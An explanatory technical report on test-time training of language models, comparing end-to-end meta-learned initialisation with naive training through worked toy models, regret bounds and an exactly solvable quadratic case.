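# End-to-end versus naive training of models that adapt at test time

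## Models that keep learning at test time

Most machine-learning models are static, meaning that their weights change only during training. The weights are the numbers that determine which output the model computes from a given input. In test-time training, the model also updates some of its weights on each input that arrives after training, usually with the same kind of small corrective steps used in training, and then makes its prediction with the updated weights. The weights before the first of these updates are the starting point, or initialisation, written $W_0$.

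Developers can train an ordinary static model and begin updating it once it is in use, or they can run the updates during training as well, to find a starting point that works well once the model has been updated. The second approach takes more compute, and researchers disagree about when it gives better results.

### Loss, gradient steps and next-token prediction

The running example is a language model, which receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one prediction, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

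Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves every weight against its entry, by an amount proportional to the entry and to a constant, the learning rate $\eta$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W).$$

With a very small learning rate the weights hardly move. With a very large one they overshoot, and the loss can go up.

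Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. This is as true of a document a user has just supplied as of the training text. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) therefore describes every incoming token as both a prediction target and a training signal.

### Three tokens

Suppose a text has three tokens, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. A static model predicts $x_2$, then $x_3$, and uses the weights $W_0$ both times. With test-time training the same text goes like this:

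1. The model predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$, using $W_0$.
2. The token $x_2$ arrives. The model's loss on it is $\ell_2(W_0)$, and one gradient step on that loss gives new weights, $W' = W_0 - \eta\nabla\ell_2(W_0)$.
3. The model predicts $x_3$ from $x_2$, using $W'$.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this sequence to isolate what the update contributes. Its toy model has access only to the latest token, so a static version cannot use $x_1$ when it predicts $x_3$. In the updated version, $x_1$ can still affect the prediction through the weights, because the step that produced $W'$ involved $x_1$.

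An even smaller model has a vocabulary of two words, *red* and *blue*, and a single weight $w$, which sets the probability of *blue* to $1/(1+e^{-w})$ whatever the previous word was. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and the text is *red blue blue*. The model gives the second word probability 0.5, a loss of 0.69. The gradient of that loss is −0.5, so a step with learning rate 1 moves $w$ to 0.5 and raises the probability of *blue* to 0.62. The loss on the third word is then 0.47, whereas a static model's would still be 0.69. If the third word had been *red*, the update would have raised the loss to 0.97. Updating on a text helps when the earlier part is informative about the later part, as it usually is in ordinary writing, where names recur and topics persist.

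A longer text repeats the cycle. Put a start marker $x_0$ in front, so that $x_1$ also has something before it, and let $\ell_t(W)$ be the loss on token $x_t$ with weights $W$. The rule is then

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

The loss on $x_t$ is computed with $W_{t-1}$, the weights before the update on $x_t$, so learning from $x_t$ cannot lower that loss. The weights normally return to $W_0$ at the end of each text. The adapted loss is the average loss over a text under this procedure, and the unadapted loss is the average loss on the same text with the weights fixed at $W_0$.

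### Weights as memory

A static model can still use context. Nearly all current language models build on the Transformer, a network that alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Attention carries information from one token to another. It stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. For each new token, it compares a query vector with the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best. Full attention does this over the entire text, so its recall is nearly lossless, but each new token takes more computation than the one before. According to *Reimagining LLM Memory*, an NVIDIA blog post on the same research, the ten-millionth token takes a million times as long to process as the tenth.

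Sliding-window attention caps this computation by comparing each new token only with the latest $k$ tokens. Tandon and colleagues set $k$ to about 8,000 in their main experiments, on texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so most of a long text ends up outside the window, where attention alone can't reach it.

Weight updates can retain information from passages that have left the context window. A gradient step on a passage stores a compressed form of it in the weights, which stay the same size however long the text becomes, so the computation per token stays constant. The compression tends to keep what helps predict the rest of the text and drop incidental detail, such as an exact string of digits that appeared once. Tandon and colleagues compare the updated weights to long-term memory and the window to short-term memory.

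The token-by-token rule above is too unstable and too slow for large models. A step based on one token can by chance be enormous, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each needs the result of the one before. So Tandon and colleagues take one step per chunk of about 1,000 tokens, using the average loss over the chunk. The window must be at least as long as the chunk, or some tokens would leave it before the weights were updated on them. Tandon and colleagues also update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network. Researchers call the weights that change at test time fast weights and the rest slow weights.

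### Two loops and a choice

The updates at test time are the inner loop. The outer loop is the training beforehand, which sets $W_0$ and everything else that stays fixed at test time. To prepare a model for updating, developers run the inner loop inside the outer loop. They treat a training document as a test document, run the updates on it, and record the loss of the predictions along the way. Then they adjust $W_0$ to reduce that loss and go on to the next document. This training minimises the adapted loss. The alternative, which takes less computation, omits the inner loop from training and minimises the unadapted loss.

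The starting point can be trained to predict well as it stands or to predict well after updating. A model that does the first often does the second, but two starting points that perform identically before updating can perform differently after it. A small change to the red-and-blue model shows this. If we replace the weight $w$ with the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, the starting points $(u,v) = (0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both make the product zero. Both give *blue* a probability of 0.5, and their losses before updating are equal on every possible text.

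When *blue* arrives, the model takes one gradient step with learning rate 1. Starting from $(0,0)$, the weights don't change, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are zero. Starting from $(0,2)$, the step moves $u$ to 1, so the product becomes 2 and the probability of *blue* rises to 0.88. This makes $(0,2)$ a much better starting point than $(0,0)$ if the texts tend to repeat their words, but a worse one if they tend to alternate, because a following *red* would get a probability of only 0.12. Training on the unadapted loss doesn't favor either point, while training on the adapted loss favors the one that suits the texts.

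Real networks have a vast number of weight settings that give nearly the same predictions, so it is plausible that some of them update better than others. Ordinary training finds weights that update well in some cases but not in others, so this has to be tested case by case.

### Where the idea came from

Weights that change at two speeds date to the 1980s. Von der Malsburg used fast-changing weights in 1981 to bind features together temporarily. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a network a slow weight, which held long-term knowledge, and a fast weight, which decayed towards zero. The effective weight was the sum of the two. They taught a network 100 random associations, then five new ones that interfered with the old. When they rehearsed only some of the old associations, the others improved too, because the fast weights temporarily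 cancelled the interference. Once the fast weights had decayed, the new associations came back. The same error signal trained both kinds of weight, and the procedure did not optimize the slow weights for how the fast weights would later change.

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, went further by training one network to produce weight changes for a second network, which acted as short-term memory. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) had tested the scheme a year earlier with a simulated driver who parks in one of three slots. The system must later output where the car is, which it can do only if the slot has changed the second network's weights. Schmidhuber trained the first network on the errors that the second made with its changed weights. In present terms, the outer loop already minimised a loss measured after the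 weights had changed, though the changes came from a network's output and not from a gradient step on the input.

Language modelling arrived at test-time updates separately. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) observed that if a new person's name keeps recurring in a test text, a static model gives it a tiny probability every time. They therefore took a static model trained in the ordinary way and continued training it during testing, in a single pass with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. They compared this to older cache techniques, which raise the probability of recently used words, but noted that a neural network also generalises, so many occurrences of "dog" make "cat" more likely as well. In 2017 Krause and colleagues extended the method, by then called dynamic evaluation, in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, and traced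 it to Mikolov's work of 2010 and 2012 and to a 2013 paper by Graves. The usual attribution to 2010 therefore holds for neural language models, though Mikolov and colleagues cite Mahoney, who studied online training of predictive networks for data compression in 2000.

Training a model's starting weights to prepare them for later gradient steps became a widely used method with *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). The paper's method, MAML, trains on many tasks, each a small learning problem such as telling apart a few kinds of object from a handful of labelled photographs. For each sampled task, it takes one or a few gradient steps on the task's examples and measures the error of the adapted weights on fresh examples from the same task. It then changes the shared starting weights to reduce that error. Training over many tasks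 in order to learn new ones faster is called meta-learning, and MAML does this by learning a set of initial weights.

The term test-time training comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted a classifier to handle photographs unlike its training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. A text provides its own prediction targets but a photograph does not, so they created a task that needed no labels. They rotated the test image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, had the network predict the angle, took ten gradient steps on that loss, and then classified the image. The standard version discarded the update after each image, while an online version carried it over to the next. They trained the network on both the classification and rotation losses, without simulating the test-time updates.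 *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) covers the wider family of methods that adapt a trained model to unlabelled test data before predicting.

In 2025, Tandon and colleagues combined dynamic evaluation as the inner loop with a MAML-style outer loop. They name a 2022 paper by Clark and colleagues as their closest forerunner; it added a single fast-weight layer, with a trained starting point, at the end of a Transformer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), whose inner loop takes gradient steps on a set of reasoning attempts, treats training for such updates as "naturally a meta-learning problem". *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead adds updates to a model whose ordinary training is over, because methods that need special training cannot readily be applied to language models that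 companies have already released.

### One name for the naive objective

Training a model to minimise its loss before adaptation, then updating it at test time anyway, has several names. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, call it non-adaptive learning. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, call it joint training, meaning training on all tasks at once, and Tandon and colleagues call it TTT-naive. This report uses "the naive objective" throughout. Sun and colleagues use "joint training" differently, for a model trained on the classification and rotation losses together and then left fixed at test time.

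"End-to-end" also has two uses. Tandon and colleagues call the inner loop end-to-end when its updates minimise the same loss used to score the model, and the outer loop end-to-end when training minimises the adapted model's loss. From here on, "the end-to-end objective" means the outer-loop objective.

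## Two training objectives and what each guarantees

On a text $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, test-time training turns $W_0$ into $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on by the rule $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$, where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $x_t$. Tandon and colleagues define the end-to-end objective for this text as

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0; X) = \frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_1) + \dots + \ell_T(W_{T-1})}{T}$$

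and the naive objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}}(W_0; X) = \frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_0) + \dots + \ell_T(W_0)}{T}.$$

The formulas differ only in the subscripts of $W$. Below, $J(W_0)$ and $J_{\text{naive}}(W_0)$ are their averages over all the texts the model might be given, weighted by each text's probability.

The naive objective uses the weights $W_0$ to predict every token in the text. The end-to-end objective uses them directly only for the first token, and they affect later predictions only through the updated weights. If $W_0$ would predict the hundredth token badly, this doesn't increase the end-to-end loss as long as the 99 updates before it have corrected the problem. Tandon and colleagues suspect that this makes the model's task easier, because a static model has to handle every possible future, which leaves less capacity for any particular one.

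The objectives coincide when $\eta = 0$. They also coincide when the model updates only once per chunk and the chunk is as long as the text, because then no prediction comes after an update. Tandon and colleagues pre-train on texts of about 8,000 tokens, so a chunk of 8,000 tokens is equivalent to no test-time training. For shorter chunks, everything in this section still holds if $t$ counts chunks instead of tokens and $\ell_t$ is the average loss over a chunk.

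The loss $\ell_t(W_{t-1})$ is a training loss because its gradient drives the next update, and a test loss because it scores the prediction of $x_t$. Training loss usually understates test loss because the weights have already adjusted to the examples, but here the model predicts each token before updating on it. Tandon and colleagues therefore conclude that it is fair to compare this loss with the test loss of a static model. MAML has to set aside fresh examples from each task to measure test loss, whereas every token of a text is new when it arrives. Liu and Liu keep the same order of scoring and updating in a more general objective, which allows any update rule in place of the plain gradient step.

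### Gradients that agree

For small steps, a first-order expansion shows how the two objectives differ. Unrolling the update rule gives

$$W_{t-1} = W_0 - \eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\nabla\ell_s(W_{s-1}).$$

If the weights have not moved far, the gradients along the way are close to the gradients at $W_0$, and the loss near $W_0$ is close to a straight line. Then

$$\ell_t(W_{t-1}) \approx \ell_t(W_0) - \eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\nabla\ell_t(W_0)\cdot\nabla\ell_s(W_0),$$

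with an error of order $\eta^2$. Averaging over the text gives

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0;X) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}}(W_0;X) - \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{s<t}\nabla\ell_t(W_0)\cdot\nabla\ell_s(W_0).$$

The dot product of two gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, in which case a step that lowers the loss on $x_s$ also lowers the loss on $x_t$. A starting point can therefore have a low end-to-end objective because it predicts well before any update, or because its gradients on different parts of the same text point in similar directions. The naive objective measures only how well it predicts before any update.

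We can check the expansion on the red-and-blue model with one weight $w$. At $w = 0$, the gradient is −0.5 on *blue* and 0.5 on *red*. For the text *blue blue* with $\eta = 1$, the expansion gives a loss of 0.69 − 0.25 = 0.44 on the second word, and the true value is 0.47. If the second word is *red*, the expansion gives 0.94 and the true value is 0.97.

At a minimum of the naive objective, the gradient averaged over all texts is zero. The average gradient on one particular text usually isn't, because the text has its own names, subject and style. The agreement term measures how much the updates can gain from these features. Its size depends on the starting point, even among starting points with identical predictions. In the two-weight version of the model, where the product $uv$ replaces $w$, both $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ give $uv = 0$. At $(0,0)$ all the gradients are zero, so the agreement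 is too, while at $(0,2)$ the dot product for two *blue*s is 1.

The approximation also fails in that last case. With $\eta = 1$, the expansion puts the loss after the update at 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, but a cross-entropy cannot be negative, and the true value is 0.13. Nichol and colleagues expanded the gradient of MAML's objective in the same way, and they warn that the expansion holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small. Within that range, they found that MAML's gradient has two parts. One leads towards the minimum of the naive objective, and the other increases the dot product between gradients on different batches of the same task. The second part's weight relative to the first grows in proportion to both the step size and the number of steps.

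Other researchers have made gradient agreement a goal in itself. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) presents Fish, a training method that takes its batches from different domains, meaning data from different sources. The paper adapts the expansion of Nichol and colleagues to show that Fish approximately maximises the dot product between the batches' gradients when the inner learning rate is small.

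Nichol and colleagues also describe a task family where the naive objective does not help. Each task is a sine wave with a random phase and an amplitude between 0.1 and 5. The model gets a few points on the curve and has to fit the rest. Averaged over all phases, the waves cancel, so the naive minimiser outputs zero everywhere, and many weight settings of a neural network do that. The starting points found by MAML also output roughly zero before adaptation, as do those found by Reptile, a simpler method that repeatedly trains on one task and moves the starting point towards the trained weights. After Reptile training, though, a small network that takes 32 gradient steps on ten points fits the whole wave closely, including the stretches between the points. The naive objective is equally low for all these networks, so minimising it does not favour the ones that adapt well.

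### What the end-to-end objective guarantees

Let $W_E$ be a starting point that minimises the expected adapted loss $J$. By definition, $J(W_E) \le J(W)$ for every other starting point $W$, and this holds for any network and any loss.

The guarantee for end-to-end training holds only if training reaches a global minimum of $J$, not just a local one. Training also needs so much data that the average over the training texts equals the average over the whole distribution, and the test texts have to come from that same distribution. The test-time updates have to match the simulated ones in learning rate, chunk length, choice of fast weights and length of text. Real training meets these conditions approximately at best, and sometimes it misses one by enough that naive training does better.

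The conditions under which training can reach a global minimum are known only for special cases. *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) analyses a single gradient step on losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$. The losses must also have gradients of at most $G$, curvature of at most $\beta$, and curvature that changes at a rate of at most $\rho$. If the step size is at most the smaller of $1/(2\beta)$ and $\mu/(8\rho G)$, the adapted loss is also strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu/8$, so it has one minimum, which ordinary gradient methods find. According to the paper, this was the first proof under any assumptions that a MAML-like objective can be optimised efficiently.

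The guarantees are weaker outside convex problems. Molybog and Lavaei (2020), in *When Does MAML Objective Have Benign Landscape?*, study non-convex losses with no bad local minima, which are points where a local search would get stuck above the global minimum. Their example is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem of steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. They prove that for a single task and a small enough step, the adapted loss has no bad local minima either. With several tasks, the adapted loss can have bad local minima, even if the tasks differ only by a constant factor in the cost.

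Overshooting can create local minima when training averages the adapted loss over several tasks. A single task's adapted loss is lowest at its optimum, but it is equally low at any other point from which one gradient step lands exactly on the optimum. Multiplying the task's loss by a constant rescales the gradient, which moves those other points but not the optimum. When training averages tasks whose losses differ by such constants, the other points no longer coincide and can become local minima with a higher loss than the optimum. Because this can happen even when tasks share an optimum, we shouldn't assume that training a deep network on varied documents reaches the global minimum.

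Even when every condition is met, the guarantee only compares starting points with one another, and the best of them may still be poor. Finn and colleagues use the same comparison when tasks arrive one after another. Their learner chooses each new starting point by minimising the adapted loss over all the tasks so far. They prove that its total loss exceeds that of the best single starting point, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) criticises this comparison. It argues that a starting point matters only for how well it helps the model do within each task, so matching the best one means little if that one still leaves the model far from the weights that suit the task. It proposes comparing the learner with the best weights for each task instead.

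The guarantee also doesn't cover static models, because it only compares starting points that all go through the updates. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each word is *red* or *blue*. In the one-weight model the best static weight is 0, with a loss of 0.693 on every word. With $\eta = 1$, the weight after a *blue* is exactly 1 higher than after a *red*, whatever the starting point. The weight can't be 0 in both cases, so the expected loss on the following word is above 0.693. From a start at $w = 0$ it is 0.724. End-to-end training would find the best starting point for these updates, but the model would still do better without them.

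If the outer loop can also choose the learning rate, and zero is one of the options, then the candidates include the best static model, so the best combination of starting point and learning rate is at least as good as that model. Liu and Liu's objective allows this, since the outer loop can train coefficients of the update rule along with the weights. With a fixed learning rate, training might still find a starting point where the updates have no effect, such as $(0,0)$ in the two-weight model, but such a point need not exist in general.

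### What the naive objective guarantees

Small updates cannot change the loss much, so a model with a low unadapted loss must have a fairly low adapted loss too. To put a number on this, suppose that no gradient is longer than $G$ anywhere the updates take the weights. Each step then moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, and after $t-1$ steps they lie within $\eta G(t-1)$ of $W_0$. The loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, so

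$$|\ell_t(W_{t-1}) - \ell_t(W_0)| \le \eta G^2 (t-1).$$

The average of $t-1$ over the text is $(T-1)/2$. At any starting point, therefore, the two objectives differ by at most

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta G^2 (T-1).$$

Let $W_N$ minimise the naive objective and $W_E$ the end-to-end one. The price of starting from $W_N$ splits into three terms:

$$J(W_N) - J(W_E) = \underbrace{J(W_N) - J_{\text{naive}}(W_N)}_{\le\, B} + \underbrace{J_{\text{naive}}(W_N) - J_{\text{naive}}(W_E)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{J_{\text{naive}}(W_E) - J(W_E)}_{\le\, B}.$$

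The outer terms each compare the two objectives at a single point, so each is at most $B$. The middle term cannot be positive, because $W_N$ minimises $J_{\text{naive}}$. So the adapted loss of the naive minimiser exceeds the optimum by at most $2B = \eta G^2(T-1)$.

The bound doesn't require convexity, but it grows in proportion to the length of the text and soon becomes too loose to rule anything out. In the one-weight model, the gradient's magnitude is at most 1, so with $\eta = 0.1$ and a text of 100 words the bound is 9.9. A model that gives both words equal probability has a loss of only 0.69.

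The two objectives differ by at most $B$ everywhere, so test-time updates can lower the loss by at most $B$ compared with the best static model. A naively trained model's loss is guaranteed to be at most $2B$ above the optimum with updates, and at most $B$ above it without them. The bound therefore can't show that updating a naively trained model is better than leaving it alone, however small the learning rate.

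On texts of 8,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights reached a loss of 2.805 with end-to-end training and 2.825 without any test-time updates. If those figures are close to the two minima, $B$ must be at least 0.02. The upper bound on a naively trained model's adapted loss is then at least 2.845, so it allows a worse result than making no updates.

By the expansion above, $J$ is roughly $J_{\text{naive}}$ minus $\eta$ times the average agreement between gradients. If $J_{\text{naive}}$ has a single, well-defined minimum, subtracting that small term shifts the minimiser by a distance of order $\eta$. $J_{\text{naive}}$ is almost flat near its minimum, so the shift improves $J$ only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. The gain from updating is of order $\eta$ whenever the gradients agree, so with small enough steps the naive starting point captures nearly all of the available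 gain.

The assumption fails for large networks. Many of their weight settings have the same unadapted loss, as the points $(0, v)$ do in the two-weight model, but can differ in agreement. The shortfall can then be of order $\eta$, as large as the gain from updating. The setting that naive training reaches depends on its starting point and the details of the optimiser, which the naive objective doesn't control.

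### Convex losses

The bound of the previous pages grows with $T$ because it allows every update to be a step in the worst possible direction. A stronger result holds for convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards or stay straight, because each step must either bring the weights closer to any better setting or be small. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) proves this result for a learner that must choose a point in every round before seeing that round's cost function, just as a model may have to predict each token before learning from it.

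Zinkevich's algorithm takes a gradient step on each loss function once it is known. After $n$ rounds, its regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single choice made with hindsight, is of order $\sqrt n$ (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004, *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*). The original theorem, as *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) restates it, limits the learner to a bounded set and uses steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves a version that doesn't need the bounded set and uses a constant step, which fits test-time training better.

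The proof follows the distance from the current weights to any fixed setting $W^*$. Write $g_t$ for $\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$. One update changes the squared distance as follows:

$$\|W_t - W^*\|^2 = \|W_{t-1} - W^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(W_{t-1} - W^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Convexity implies that $g_t\cdot(W_{t-1}-W^*)$ is at least $\ell_t(W_{t-1}) - \ell_t(W^*)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

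$$\ell_t(W_{t-1}) - \ell_t(W^*) \le \frac{\|W_{t-1}-W^*\|^2 - \|W_t-W^*\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

Summed over the text, the distances cancel except for the first and the last, and the last only helps. Dividing by $T$ and using the limit $G$ on the gradients leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W^*) + \frac{\|W_0 - W^*\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

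The left side is the adapted loss. On the right, $W^*$ can be the weights that best fit this text, which can't be known before reading it. The last term is the extra loss from having to predict each token before seeing it. The starting weights $W_0$ affect the right side only through $\|W_0 - W^*\|^2/(2\eta T)$, which shrinks as the text gets longer.

The one-weight model is convex, so the result applies. Suppose a text has 100 words in random order, 80 of them *blue*. The best fixed weight is 1.39, with a loss of 0.50. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.14, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.64, below the 0.69 of a model that stays at 0. This guarantee applies to a naively trained model if texts rich in *red* are as common as texts rich in *blue*, because the naive minimiser is then 0. But 0.14 is the best learning rate in hindsight, and choosing it requires knowing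 the distance to $W^*$ and all the future gradients, as Orabona notes in his textbook.

The regret bound holds for each text separately, whatever its source, even if an adversary chose the tokens one by one. The end-to-end guarantee holds only on average, and only if the test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts.

Meta-learning theory turns the regret bound into a training method. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) treats the bound for each task as a function of the starting point and the learning rate, and chooses both to make the average bound small. The average of $\|W_0 - W^*\|^2$ over tasks is smallest when $W_0$ is the mean of the tasks' best weights, where it equals their variance $V^2$. The regret on a task of $m$ steps is then on average of order $GV\sqrt m$, compared with $GD\sqrt m$ without learning from other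 tasks, where $D$ is the radius of the set of allowed weights. The improvement is large if the tasks' best weights lie close together. The paper's simplest algorithm starts each task from the average of the best weights found on all earlier tasks. A second procedure learns the learning rate, because the right step size depends on $V$, which is not known in advance.

Khodak and colleagues let the starting point drift when the environment changes over time. They also learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that weights all tasks can share hardly move while those that must differ between tasks move a lot. Learning these rates comes close to finding from data how to divide a network into slow and fast weights.

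This method minimises an upper bound on the adapted loss, so it is a third objective alongside the naive and end-to-end ones. In the convex case, it also shows how much naive training raises the bound. Averaged over texts, the squared distance from the naive minimiser to each text's best weights is $V^2$ plus the squared distance from the naive minimiser to the mean of those weights. Only the second term is due to naive training, which therefore raises the bound by that term divided by $2\eta T$.

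Suppose that half of all texts are 99 per cent *blue* and the other half are evenly mixed. The best weights for the two halves are 4.6 and 0, with a mean of 2.3. The naive minimiser matches the overall share of *blue*, 74.5 per cent, so it is 1.07. With $\eta = 0.1$, starting from the naive minimiser instead of the mean raises the bound by 0.075 for texts of 100 words and by 0.0075 for texts of 1,000. The actual losses may rank the two starting points differently, because these figures compare only upper bounds. When the losses are quadratic and have the same curvature for every text, the naive minimiser equals the mean. Linear regression allows an exact comparison of the two starting points.

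All of this depends on convexity, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose every text is either all *blue* or all *red*, equally often. The naive objective is then lowest wherever $uv = 0$, which includes both $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$. At $(0,0)$ the weights never move, so the loss stays at 0.69 throughout the text. Starting from $(0,2)$ with $\eta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.13 after the first word and to 0.07 after the second. The gap in total loss between the two starting points grows with the length of the text here.

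### How little is "little guarantee"?

Tandon and colleagues write that there is "little guarantee" that a model that minimises the naive objective will also have a low test loss after updating. Nichol and colleagues wrote earlier that the usual practice of pre-training a network and then fine-tuning it has "no guarantee" of finding a good starting point.

Tandon and colleagues' pessimism about naive training is justified for deep networks, because the only bound that covers them, $\eta G^2(T-1)$, can't show that updating a naively trained model is worth doing. It is too strong for convex losses, where a naively trained model has a regret bound on every text, and the bound improves with length. Tandon and colleagues care about long texts, but the convex bound doesn't apply to their model because the layers they update sit inside a Transformer, whose loss is not convex in its weights.

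A guarantee does not always require differentiating through the updates. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses simple linear models that generate a sequence token by token. Training takes a gradient step after every token. At test time, the model takes the same kind of step after every token it generates, then returns to its original weights when the sequence is complete. The paper measures coverage, which is roughly whether the model assigns good responses enough probability for later training to find and reinforce them. Its bound on coverage under this scheme does not get worse as sequences grow longer, and is slightly better than its bound for ordinary next-token prediction. The scheme matches training to testing with less computation than the end-to-end objective, though the proof covers only linear models.

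The end-to-end guarantee is weaker in practice than its one-line proof suggests, because nobody can check that a deep network has reached a global minimum. Still, on texts the model has not trained on before, the average of $\mathcal{L}$ is an unbiased estimate of the adapted loss, and every outer-loop step is designed to reduce it. A developer who trains on the naive objective can also estimate the adapted loss by running the updates on held-out texts, but the training is not designed to reduce that loss.

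## A case that can be solved exactly

When every task's loss is a quadratic function of the weights, both starting points have formulas, so we can compare them directly instead of through bounds. With a single weight $w$, a quadratic loss has the form

$$f(w) = \frac{a}{2}(w - c)^2.$$

Here $c$ is the task's optimum, the weight that fits the task best, and $a$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises away from $c$. The gradient is $a(w-c)$. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and is trained on the squared error, has a loss of this form plus a constant for noise in the data.

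### Two tasks and one step

Suppose half the tasks are hard, with curvature 0.2 and optimum 1, and the other half are easy, with curvature 1 and optimum 0. At test time, the model takes one step with learning rate 1 on the exact gradient of its task's loss.

On an easy task, the step takes any starting $w$ to $w - w = 0$, the optimum. On a hard task, it takes $w$ to $w - 0.2(w-1) = 0.8w + 0.2$, which closes only a fifth of the distance to 1.

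The naive objective averages the two losses before the step:

$$J_{\text{naive}}(w) = \tfrac12\cdot 0.1(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.5\,w^2 = 0.05(w-1)^2 + 0.25w^2.$$

Its derivative, $0.1(w-1) + 0.5w$, is zero at $w = 1/6$. At this weight, the hard task's loss is $0.1\times(5/6)^2 = 0.069$ and the easy task's is $0.5\times(1/6)^2 = 0.014$, so the average unadapted loss is 0.042. The adaptation step brings the easy task's loss to 0. On the hard task, it moves the weight from 1/6 to 1/3, where the loss is $0.1\times(2/3)^2 = 0.044$, so the average adapted loss is 0.022.

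The end-to-end objective averages the losses after the step. Easy tasks contribute nothing, whatever the starting point. On a hard task the weight ends up at a distance of $0.8(1-w)$ from the optimum, so

$$J(w) = \tfrac12\cdot 0.1\times 0.64\,(w-1)^2 = 0.032(w-1)^2.$$

The adapted loss is lowest at $w = 1$, where it is 0. Before the step, the same starting point has a loss of 0 on hard tasks and 0.5 on easy ones, an average of 0.25.

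So before adapting, the better starting point has six times the loss of the naive one. A developer who compared the two models by their unadapted loss would discard the one that solves every task after adapting. Naive training settles near 0 because errors on the steep, easy tasks add the most to the unadapted loss, but a single step removes those errors. The end-to-end start depends on that step. Without test-time training, its loss would rise from 0 to 0.25, while the naive start's loss would rise much less.

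### Both starting points are weighted averages

One gradient step multiplies the distance between the weight and the task's optimum by $1-\eta a$, and $K$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta a)^K$. The adapted loss is therefore

$$\frac{a}{2}(1-\eta a)^{2K}(w-c)^2,$$

which is again quadratic in the starting point, with the same optimum and a smaller curvature. Minimising the average over tasks gives

$$W_N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\,c]}{\mathbb{E}[a]}, \qquad W_E = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a(1-\eta a)^{2K}c]}{\mathbb{E}[a(1-\eta a)^{2K}]},$$

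where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. Each starting point is a weighted average of the tasks' optima. The naive start weights a task by its curvature, and the end-to-end start discounts that weight by how much of the error the update will remove. In the example, the hard and easy tasks have naive weights of 0.2 and 1, and end-to-end weights of 0.128 and 0.

Finn and colleagues derived the one-step version for any number of weights, where the curvature becomes a matrix $A$ and the factor $1-\eta a$ becomes $I - \eta A$. Gao and Sener (2020) reached the same formulas in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*. Charles and Konečný (2021) derived the version for $K$ steps in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*.

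The formulas generally give different starting points. Finn and colleagues point out that they give the same one when all tasks share the same curvature, because the discount is then the same for every task and cancels. In linear regression the curvature depends only on the inputs, so this condition holds when all tasks have the same input distribution, no matter how much their correct outputs differ.

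The sine-wave tasks of the previous section fit this description if the points on each wave come from the same range. A linear model with fixed features would have the same curvature on every wave, so naive training would find its best starting point. MAML's advantage on those tasks must therefore come from the network learning its features, which the linear model cannot do.

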